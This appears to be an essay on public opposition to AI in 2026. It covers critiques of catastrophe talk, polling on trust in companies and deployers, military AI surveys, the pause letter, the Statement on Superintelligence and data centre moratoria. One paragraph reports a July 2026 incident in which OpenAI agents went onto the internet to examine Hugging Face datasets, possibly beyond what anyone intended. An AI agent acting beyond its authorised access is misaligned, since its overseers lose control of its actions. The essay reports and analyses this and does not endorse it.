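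Schneier and Sanders also criticise proposals to pause AI research for not addressing the social problems behind AI's development. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a pause to prevent layoffs, but not to someone who wants time to solve misalignment. The disagreement is easy to miss because both sides talk about existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues use the term for human extinction, while the Berkman Klein Center's *The fight against AI datacenters is important* (2026) quotes Schneier and Sanders calling the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today".

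### Does protest against "AI" help AI companies?

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that the word "AI" doesn't refer to any single kind of thing. People use it for statistical methods, chatbots, data centres and machines that don't exist yet. Posters at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for how much water chatbots use. Activists who vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. Luccioni and LaCroix say that protesters who treat all this as one enemy make AI seem like a single independent agent, which is how AI companies like to present it.

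Luccioni and LaCroix's best example of how calling different kinds of program "AI" helps companies concerns the climate. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in 2026 that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". According to Luccioni and LaCroix, the programs most useful for climate science are mainly small ones that make predictions. The data centre boom is for large language models, which use far more energy and have done little for the climate so far. Because people call both AI, the benefits of the small programs can seem to justify the emissions of the large ones.

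Luccioni and LaCroix also discuss an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI had developed went onto the internet to examine datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They complain that talk of "rogue" AI made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of the technology, and they point out that AI companies are subject to the same laws on negligence and consumer protection as any other company. This is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but what the agents did still matters, because if they acted in a way that nobody intended, the same thing could happen at a company with better security.

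Luccioni and LaCroix are less convincing when they say that protest ends up strengthening the companies. They don't measure this effect, and some of their own evidence suggests the opposite. They report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted the construction of data centres amid public opposition and strain on local resources. Protest can obstruct AI companies' building plans even when its slogans are vague about what AI is.

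Many warnings of catastrophe concern a specific kind of system, a general-purpose AI that could plan better than people and pursue its own goals. Critics may doubt that anyone will build it, but they can tell what the warning is about.

### Is talk of catastrophe marketing?

Luccioni and LaCroix also describe alarm about AI as "sophisticated marketing hype". A company that says its product could destroy civilisation implies that the product is extremely powerful and therefore valuable. Warnings can also lead to expensive licensing rules that large companies can afford but small competitors can't. Luccioni and LaCroix say the main people spreading these warnings are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

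This may well explain some of what chief executives say. It doesn't show that they are wrong, since a company that sells smoke alarms also profits from warning people about fires. It also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said in 2023 that he was leaving Google mainly to criticise it freely. In the same year, academics, politicians and philanthropists joined technology executives in signing a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

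In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. This complaint counts against the idea that frightening the public is good for business, because if it were, companies should be glad when their employees join in. Uuk, who helped collect these examples, works for the Future of Life Institute, which itself warns about such risks, but Hinton's departure and the whistleblowers' complaint are on the public record.

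Chiang considered the marketing explanation in 2017 and rejected it. He wrote that if warnings about superintelligence were meant to distract people from Facebook's use of their data, Mark Zuckerberg should have been the loudest, but Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang thought the fears were probably genuine. Nick Clegg, head of global affairs at Facebook's parent company, Meta, later played down "futuristic" predictions as well. Meta had as much reason as its rivals to make AI sound powerful, so commercial interest doesn't always lead to alarm.

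There is also little evidence that alarm attracts investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings were also increasing. Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both increases, by impressing investors and worrying researchers.

Hinton's resignation shows that marketing doesn't explain every warning, but he could be sincere and still be wrong about how dangerous AI is.

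### Does talk of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Even sincere warnings of an AI catastrophe could distract from biased software, misinformation or lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". An essay in *Scientific American* accused corporate laboratories of publishing research that misdirects regulators towards "imaginary scenarios".

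Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings affect the public in this way. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

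Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating. "Clear" means the result remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many effects.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
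| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (clear) | – | +0.25 (clear) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (clear) | – | +0.12 (not clear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (not clear) | +0.07 (not clear) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not clear) |

If existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating did. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it, and participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not consistently less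 worried about immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias and job losses. But the participants read a handful of headlines once and answered questions about them, which is very different from following the news for years. By 2024 many of them, including those in the control group, would already have heard about AI and extinction, so the experiment would have missed any change that years of coverage had made to their priorities.

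More importantly, a participant can rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them, whereas a legislature that spends a month on rogue AI can't spend the same month on hiring software. The critics were complaining mainly about regulators, newspapers and research funding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. To find out, researchers would have to study what governments and funders did, and estimate what they would have done without the warnings.

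Swoboda and colleagues give mixed examples from government. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller models. His decisions were the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction claim were true, though they don't show what other bills legislators might have written in the time they spent on the one he vetoed.

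## Do members of the public distrust AI or the people who run it?

Many people distrust both AI and the people who run it, but most polls can't show how much they distrust each. Pollsters usually ask about "AI" without saying who would use it, or about AI companies without saying what the companies would do with it. Researchers studying attitudes to genetically modified crops had the same problem in the 1990s, and some of what they learned applies to AI.

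### What researchers learned from genetically modified crops

*The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (Siegrist, 2000) tested a model of why people accept gene technology. In this model, trust in the institutions that use the technology affects acceptance indirectly, by leading people to expect more benefit and less risk from it.

If this is right, an institutional objection can look like a performance objection. A shopper who distrusts seed companies may tell a pollster that modified maize is unsafe and never mention the companies. Better safety data won't reassure her if the same companies produced it. But the belief could also cause the distrust, since someone who thinks the maize is unsafe has a reason to distrust the people who sell it.

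The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought trust mattered much less. He pointed out that the correlation between trust and perceived risk was only about 0.3, so trust would account for only about 9% (the square of 0.3) of the variation in how much risk people saw. His explanation was that people think there are limits to what experts know. Someone could believe that every scientist involved is honest and still worry about effects that none of them has discovered. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) also argued that the usual models leave out another objection to the technology itself, the feeling that it tampers with nature.

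Researchers still disagree about when trust matters. An influential study of 90 students, published in 2000, found that trust in the authorities was related to perceived risk only when people felt they knew little about the subject. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 risks and got results that contradicted it. A further analysis, which they hadn't planned, suggested that people depend more on trust when they feel they have too little personal control over a danger. If so, trust should matter more for police cameras, which residents can't avoid, than for a chatbot they can close.

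The best evidence that people were thinking about institutions comes from focus groups. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2002) describes 55 of them, held between 1998 and 2000 in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants knew little about genetics, but their concerns mostly didn't depend on mistaken beliefs about it. They asked who would benefit from genetically modified crops, who had decided to develop them, whether regulators could stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

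Participants relied most on what they knew of how institutions had behaved in the past. They often brought up BSE, or "mad cow disease", as an example of how regulators normally behave, whereas many officials and campaigners believed that the scandal had destroyed the public's trust in regulators.

The focus groups also complicate Sjöberg's explanation. Participants took for granted that science couldn't predict every effect of a new technology, and they didn't demand zero risk. They objected to officials who denied any uncertainty. So when people worry about unknown effects, they can be partly objecting to those who claim to know them.

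Focus groups are good for discovering people's reasons but not for measuring how common those reasons are. Some of the participants' questions, such as why anyone needed modified crops at all, also had little to do with institutions.

### Nine countries and six military uses

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studied what makes people support or oppose military AI. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses of military AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

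| | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports a decision | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for air strikes |
| A person stays involved | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat |
| AI acts by itself | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units |

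In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses, and the defence system that kills without human intervention was the least popular of the six. Even so, Britain was the only country where its average rating (3.89) fell below 4, the middle of the scale.

Jungherr and his co-authors then averaged the six ratings into one index of support and looked at which attitudes predicted it.

| Attitude | Coefficient (*b*) |
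|---|---|
| Thinks AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Is hawkish, meaning more willing to accept military force | +0.17 |
| Thinks AI is risky | +0.10 |
| Has confidence in international rules and institutions | +0.10 |
| Trusts China, Russia and the United States to act responsibly | −0.02 |
| Opposes lethal autonomy on principle | −0.01 |

Each coefficient is the predicted difference in support between people who differ by one point on that attitude but are otherwise alike. Suppose two Finnish women of the same age and education give the same answers about everything except AI's benefits, and one rates those benefits two points higher. The model predicts that her support for military AI will be 0.9 points higher. If they instead differed by two points in hawkishness, the predicted gap would be 0.34 points, and for principled opposition it would be 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from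 zero. These are associations and don't establish that one attitude causes another.

One of the statements the researchers used to measure principled opposition was that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone can believe that and still accept AI recommending evacuation routes, so it isn't surprising that the belief didn't predict support for the six uses combined.

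Principled opposition had a larger negative coefficient for the weapon that kills by itself, analysed on its own (−0.17), than for the whole index (−0.02). These coefficients are standardised to allow for people's answers varying more on some attitudes than on others. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. But it is consistent with the coefficients for principled opposition being slightly positive for the non-lethal uses (0.04) and negative for the lethal uses as a group (−0.08). The question about this weapon described a defensive system, and people might object more to an offensive one.

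People who hold the in-principle objection seem to apply it to the weapons it concerns, not to military AI in general. This is discouraging for campaigners who present autonomous weapons as the extreme end of a spectrum, because the public may not extend the objection to the rest of it. Even for the autonomous weapon, people's view of AI's benefits was a much stronger predictor than this objection, with a standardised coefficient of 0.74.

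### Why would people who fear AI support its military use?

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who thought AI was risky to be less supportive of military AI, but those people were slightly more supportive. They may fear an arms race, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous and expects her country's enemies to use it may want her own army to have it too. Or they may rate AI's risks highly just because they think it is powerful and important. They may also know more about AI, and so be more aware of both its risks and its benefits. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

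Another possible explanation is that some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make their ratings of AI's risks and of its military uses rise together. Confidence in the international order, which the researchers had also expected to reduce support, had a positive coefficient too. The habit of choosing high numbers could also hide some of the effect of principled opposition.

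If the arms race explanation is right, the survey is weaker evidence about public support for a weapons treaty than it seems. A respondent could think it appropriate for her own army to use autonomous weapons while other armies have them, and still vote for a treaty that banned them for everyone.

The survey also provides little evidence about whether people distrust the deployer, because the deployer was always a military. Hawkishness doesn't measure this, since someone can believe in military force and still think her own country's generals are reckless. The closest proxy is trust in particular countries. Americans who trusted the United States to behave responsibly in the world were slightly more supportive of military AI (0.06), but trust in China made no clear difference in China or anywhere else.

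The coefficient for AI's benefits is not purely about technology either. One of the four statements it was based on was that AI would help governments plan for the future and manage crises. A respondent who thinks her government is corrupt may disagree with that no matter how good she expects AI to be. Similarly, one of the risks was that AI would let political parties manipulate voters more successfully, which is an amplification objection.

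### Polls that change the deployer

Pollsters can test distrust of the deployer more directly by asking about the same technology used by different organizations. The Pew Research Center did this for facial recognition in a June 2019 survey of 4,272 American adults. *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement* (Smith, 2019) reports that 56% trusted the police to use it responsibly, but only 36% trusted technology companies and 18% trusted advertisers. Respondents who trusted some of these groups but not others can't have been objecting to the technology alone.

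The differences between Black and white respondents are more revealing.

| Does not trust this group to use facial recognition responsibly | White adults | Black adults |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 27% | 34% |
| Technology companies | 55% | 34% |
| Advertisers | 73% | 52% |

Among users of facial recognition, Black respondents were more distrustful than white respondents only of the police. If they had simply disliked the technology more, we would expect them to be more distrustful of everyone who used it.

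These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Pew collected them before most of the known wrongful arrests and the recent expansion of live cameras. Respondents may also have imagined a different use for each deployer, with the police searching for criminals and advertisers selling products. When Pew described particular uses, 59% accepted the police using facial recognition to assess security threats in public places, and 15% accepted advertisers using it to see how people responded to public displays. We can't tell from these answers whether people would accept advertisers using it for the same purpose as the police.

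More recent polls have asked who should control AI development. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans' top three choices to make decisions about advanced AI were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, and technology companies came fourth. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and asking who should decide prompts people to think about institutions. But just under two-thirds of respondents also supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe, so many were apparently also worried about the technology.

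Zhang and Dafoe (2020) found that Americans had low to moderate trust in governments and companies to manage AI. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, reports that people trust neither technology companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own.

### Trust in AI companies

Most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's best interests, according to *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026). A 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that Americans' trust in businesses' use of AI had declined, and that most had little or none.

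These people's objection may be to AI itself rather than to the institutions that deploy it. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI companies, but tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. People presumably dislike tobacco companies largely because cigarettes kill people. Someone might likewise distrust OpenAI because she thinks its products are dangerous.

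In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tried to separate distrust of AI companies from distrust of AI systems such as chatbots and robots, using a mid-2023 survey that asked 1,099 American adults about their trust in each. The correlation between the two was 0.67, which means they shared about 45% of their variation. Because survey answers are imprecise, the real connection is probably stronger. People who distrust the companies usually distrust the systems too, but the two attitudes aren't the same.

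The researchers then measured how well each attitude predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as AI smarter than humans. The figures in the table are standardised coefficients, adjusted for respondents' other attitudes, their background and how often they encountered AI.

| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | +0.49 | +0.59 |
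| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | Not clear |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for bans. Trust in companies predicted less support, but the effect disappeared once the researchers took perceived risk into account. This fits Siegrist's model if people who distrust the companies therefore see AI as more dangerous, and want to ban it for that reason. It would also happen if people first decided that AI was dangerous and then stopped trusting the companies, and a single survey can't show which came first.

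People who trusted the government were more willing to let it restrict AI, while people who trusted companies were less willing. So distrust of institutions doesn't always lead to support for regulation. Someone who distrusts both OpenAI and Congress may want limits on AI but doubt that anyone would enforce them properly.

The survey questions also mixed trust in the company with trust in the technology. One of the three questions about trust in companies was whether an AI's creators could control all its current and future versions, and an engineer who admired OpenAI's managers could still answer no. The data are more than three years old, and people have had much more experience with AI since then.

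### Do people like AI but dislike the industry?

Americans are using AI more while becoming more hostile to it. In a 2026 Pew poll described in Landymore's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect, even though chatbot use was higher than ever. In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

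The public's apparent hostility to AI depends partly on the survey question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, but 37% chose a middle answer. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports a much closer split in early October, with 46% viewing AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

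People may use AI and still be hostile to it because they like the product but dislike the industry, as many drivers dislike oil companies. The business commentator Solis (2026) wrote that the rebellion against AI "isn't really about AI" and that people fear losing control over their lives. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, blames the way the industry has presented itself. This explanation is probably right about some people, but the polls are equally consistent with several other explanations.

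AI's users and its critics may be different people. In the Gallup survey of Americans aged 18 to 29, 47% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025. Suppose 55% of that age group used AI every week. As few as 2% might then both use it weekly and hold that view. Pollsters would need to report the opinions of frequent users separately to show that the same people were using AI more and liking it less.

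People can also find AI useful for themselves and bad for everyone else. A student may use a chatbot for her essays because her classmates do, and still think they would all learn more if nobody had one. She objects to the technology, and would still object if a charity ran the chatbot. Tech Brew's *AI has a PR problem* (2026) reports that many in Generation Z worry about AI undermining creativity and doubt that it will improve learning. Their use of AI hadn't risen over the previous year, so there is no rise in use to reconcile with these views.

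Some people have little choice about using AI because their employers expect it. Others may have become more critical of it because they use it often and have seen its mistakes. People may also use one kind of AI and criticise another. For example, someone can ask a chatbot for recipes and still oppose autonomous weapons or a data centre near her home.

The industry may also have caused the hostility without being its target. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, Krugman notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as high as 20% within one to five years. Krugman thinks executives made such predictions to attract investors and frighten other businesses into buying AI. If people believed these predictions, they may now fear what AI will do to their jobs, whether or not they have an opinion of Anthropic.

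### What would an adequate experiment look like?

Researchers could separate these explanations better by varying the system, its performance and its deployer independently, and randomly assigning participants to versions of the same scenario. Suppose every participant reads about a police force looking for a wanted man in a city centre. The force uses either facial recognition or officers with printed photographs. Its method makes either as many mistakes as police usually do or almost none. The force either has a good record or has broken surveillance laws before. The purpose is the same in all eight versions.

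If participants rated facial recognition much lower than officers with photographs in every version, even when it made almost no mistakes and the force had a good record, that would suggest an in-principle objection. If fewer mistakes made it acceptable, their objection would be to its performance. People with an institutional objection would give the law-breaking force low ratings even when its officers used photographs. With an amplification objection, the force's record would matter much more when it had facial recognition. Researchers would need a large sample to detect this interaction, because it is a difference between two differences.

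Researchers would also have to check what participants believed. Someone who distrusts a police force may doubt a very low error rate reported for its software because she assumes the figure came from the police. Her distrust would then look like a concern about accuracy, as Siegrist's model would predict. Researchers could help detect this by asking participants afterwards how accurate they thought the system was.

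*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), which compared 12 scenarios with different kinds of AI agent in different settings, recommends asking separately whether people support a system and whether they would use it themselves. Asking both questions would help capture the views of a student who uses a chatbot but wishes nobody had it.

Many existing studies cover only part of this design. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) notes that most look at a narrow set of applications or a single sector. Friis and Riley's survey on job automation varied AI's performance but not who would own it. In the experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the deployer was always the government, and either people or AI did the work. Participants who read about AI doing routine tasks with clear benefits trusted the government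 more than those who read about people doing the work, but they also felt less in control. Trust in the deployer and unease about the technology can therefore rise together, and a poll that measured only trust would miss the unease.

The experiment by Schenk and colleagues came closer to the full design because it varied all three things, but it described organisations only by their rank. The next step would be to repeat it with police forces or armies and describe how they have treated people.

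## How do mixed objections make and break coalitions?

Researchers try to separate people's reasons for opposing AI, but campaigners often do better by leaving them mixed. One petition can attract people who fear the technology, people who distrust the companies, and people who don't want to live next to a noisy data center. They can stay allied until someone offers a concession that satisfies only some of them.

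### Agreeing on what to do but not why

People with conflicting philosophies supported the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948). The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled some of them saying that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on the principle that justifies it.

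Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. Some AI researchers worry mainly about current problems, such as biased software, and others about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas suggested that the two groups cooperate on policies they both want. For example, one person might support limits on manipulative software because companies already use it on their customers, and another because they fear a future government could use it to make its own values permanent. Both can support the same law without agreeing on which danger is greater.

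Stix and Maas recommend this when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They take some of their evidence from earlier technologies. In their account, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 reduced nanotechnology to a caricature and lost the field a chance to influence policy. Scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences, by contrast, kept to shared policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. But the treaty also suited the American and Soviet governments, so it is hard to say how much the scientists' unity contributed.

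Sometimes one member of a coalition is motivated by money. In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance of *bootleggers and Baptists* behind laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted to sell illegal alcohol when the legal sellers were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, which the bootleggers could hardly have provided.

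A law isn't bad just because bootleggers like it. But bootleggers care about the details, and would prefer a law that closes liquor shops while the police leave bootleggers alone. Baptists who ignore the drafting may end up with that law.

### The 2023 pause letter and its critics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter combined warnings about propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might one day replace people with the objection that unelected technology leaders shouldn't decide whether to take these risks. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

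The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which criticised large language models for their biases and environmental impact, among other things. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter within days. They argued that AI was already doing harm because of what people and companies did with it. They pointed to exploited workers, data that companies had taken without permission, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought the letter's talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the companies' products could do.

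The critics agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling AI-generated media. On Stix and Maas's advice, the two sides could have campaigned for that together. But the critics also cared about the reasons given for the proposals, because people who fear a mysterious machine may forget to blame the company that built it. This is a limit on incompletely theorized agreements. A campaign affects public beliefs as well as the law, so an ally who spreads a false belief can do harm even while supporting a good law.

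The critics also had little to gain from the letter's main request. A six-month pause on training larger models would not have raised any worker's pay or changed how companies used the models they already had.

The pause letter might have suited some businesses, because it set the limit at GPT-4 and a company behind OpenAI could have kept working until it caught up. Elon Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. He had been warning about AI for years, so this doesn't show that he signed for commercial reasons, but he was in a position to benefit, as bootleggers did from bans on alcohol. The letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, so nobody benefited.

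Some researchers have since tried to reconcile the two sides. In 2025 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that an existential catastrophe could build up gradually, as many smaller harms from AI weaken a society until it can't survive a further shock. If she is right, people who work on misinformation or surveillance are also reducing the risk of catastrophe, and the two sides would share a reason for the measures they both support. Her argument is unlikely to persuade someone who considers extinction a fantasy, or someone who expects a single misaligned system to take over suddenly.

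A more modest approach is to accept the other side's measures but treat them as incomplete. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that the most important questions are who controls AI and who benefits from it, but it also calls safety protocols and risk assessments for developers "necessary". Someone with this view could support a safety law and keep campaigning about corporate power after it passed.

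### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

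The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry also signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) quotes some of their reasons, which differ a great deal.

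Russell described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. That is a performance objection, which good enough evidence of safety would answer. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, also worried that nobody could control such machines, but he called creating them "immoral" as well as dangerous, which suggests an in-principle objection. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that technology companies want AI to imitate people, groom children and "make zillions of dollars serving ads". He objected mainly to the companies, and to products that have little to do with the machine Russell fears.

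The two conditions help to hold this group together because Russell gets his safety requirement and Moore could still try to persuade the public to refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. But neither condition concerns who would own the superintelligence. If one company built one that was safe and popular, it could go ahead under the statement and keep the profits, and Gordon-Levitt would have lost the argument he cared about.

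The campaign has also made its support sound more uniform than it is. In a poll the institute released with the statement, only 5% of Americans supported the current, unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". But the other 95% could include people who want only ordinary regulation. A better measure of support is the nearly two-thirds who wanted developers to wait for evidence of safety.

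### New York's data centre moratorium

The largest coalition of 2026 formed around data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. On 4 June the New York legislature passed a bill to pause state permits for one year for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it at the time, and on 14 July she issued her own one-year order pausing environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more (Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*). The stricter bill still hadn't reached her in early December, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*.

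Hochul said that progress shouldn't bring higher utility bills, noise or damage to the water supply, according to *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026). The day before her order, campaign groups sent her a letter that gave similar reasons and added fossil fuel pollution and the loss of land (Food & Water Watch, 2026). NY Renews, a coalition of nearly 400 environmental, labour and community groups, praised the bill but also blamed "a few tech oligarchs" for the threat to the state's air and water. *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026) mentions the bill's labour standards, which could appeal to a construction union that doesn't object to data centres.

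Local interests can also work against a moratorium. Maine's legislature passed one before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project at a former mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. Spotlight PA (2026) describes the national movement as "a series of distinct fights", in which Republican officials tend to talk about tax breaks and strain on the grid, and Democrats about the environment.

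This coalition could have bootleggers too. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, report that the biggest operators would rather expand their existing sites than look for new ones, so local opposition mostly hurts smaller companies. A moratorium that allowed expansions could therefore protect the "tech oligarchs" from competition. The big operators have not necessarily asked for one, and they would gain little from it in New York, which has hardly any large data centres to expand.

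### Bills, water, companies or AI?

In March 2026, 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills.

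Most of the other answers were about AI. Gallup sorted the AI answers into two categories that may overlap, so the blogger Andy Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI.

Distrust of companies is more visible in a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners. In it, 67% cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centres, and 59% cited the feeling that companies would take most of the gains from AI, according to Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). Both figures are much higher than those for similar reasons in Gallup's results, probably because people agree with more reasons when a pollster suggests them than they would think of on their own.

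The Milltown survey also suggests that the movement isn't only about people's own neighbourhoods. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that 34% of respondents would oppose a data centre near their home, but 49% supported a moratorium on new ones. So at least 15% supported a moratorium without saying they would oppose a data centre nearby. Only 8% of opponents knew of one near their home.

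The 34% is hard to reconcile with other polls. In June the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that 65% opposed a local data centre, even though respondents could choose "no opinion". In August a Heatmap Pro poll found that 75% were opposed, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*, and strong support had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year.

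### Is the data centre a stand-in?

One theory is that people who oppose data centres are really objecting to AI or to the companies behind it. A data centre is something they can stop. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* points out that opponents of AI may not be able to keep Anthropic from distributing Claude, but they can speak at a city council meeting. In Britain, Devlin's *Down with AI doom* (2026) describes marches against data centres as one way for people to resist technology companies that make them feel powerless. In a survey by her institute, 70% said it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI.

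*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that local harms can't be the real objection, because data centres are now less popular than coal plants, which raise the death rate nearby. This would be convincing if people knew how the two compare, but someone who has read that data centres drain rivers and double electricity bills could sincerely prefer to live near a coal plant.

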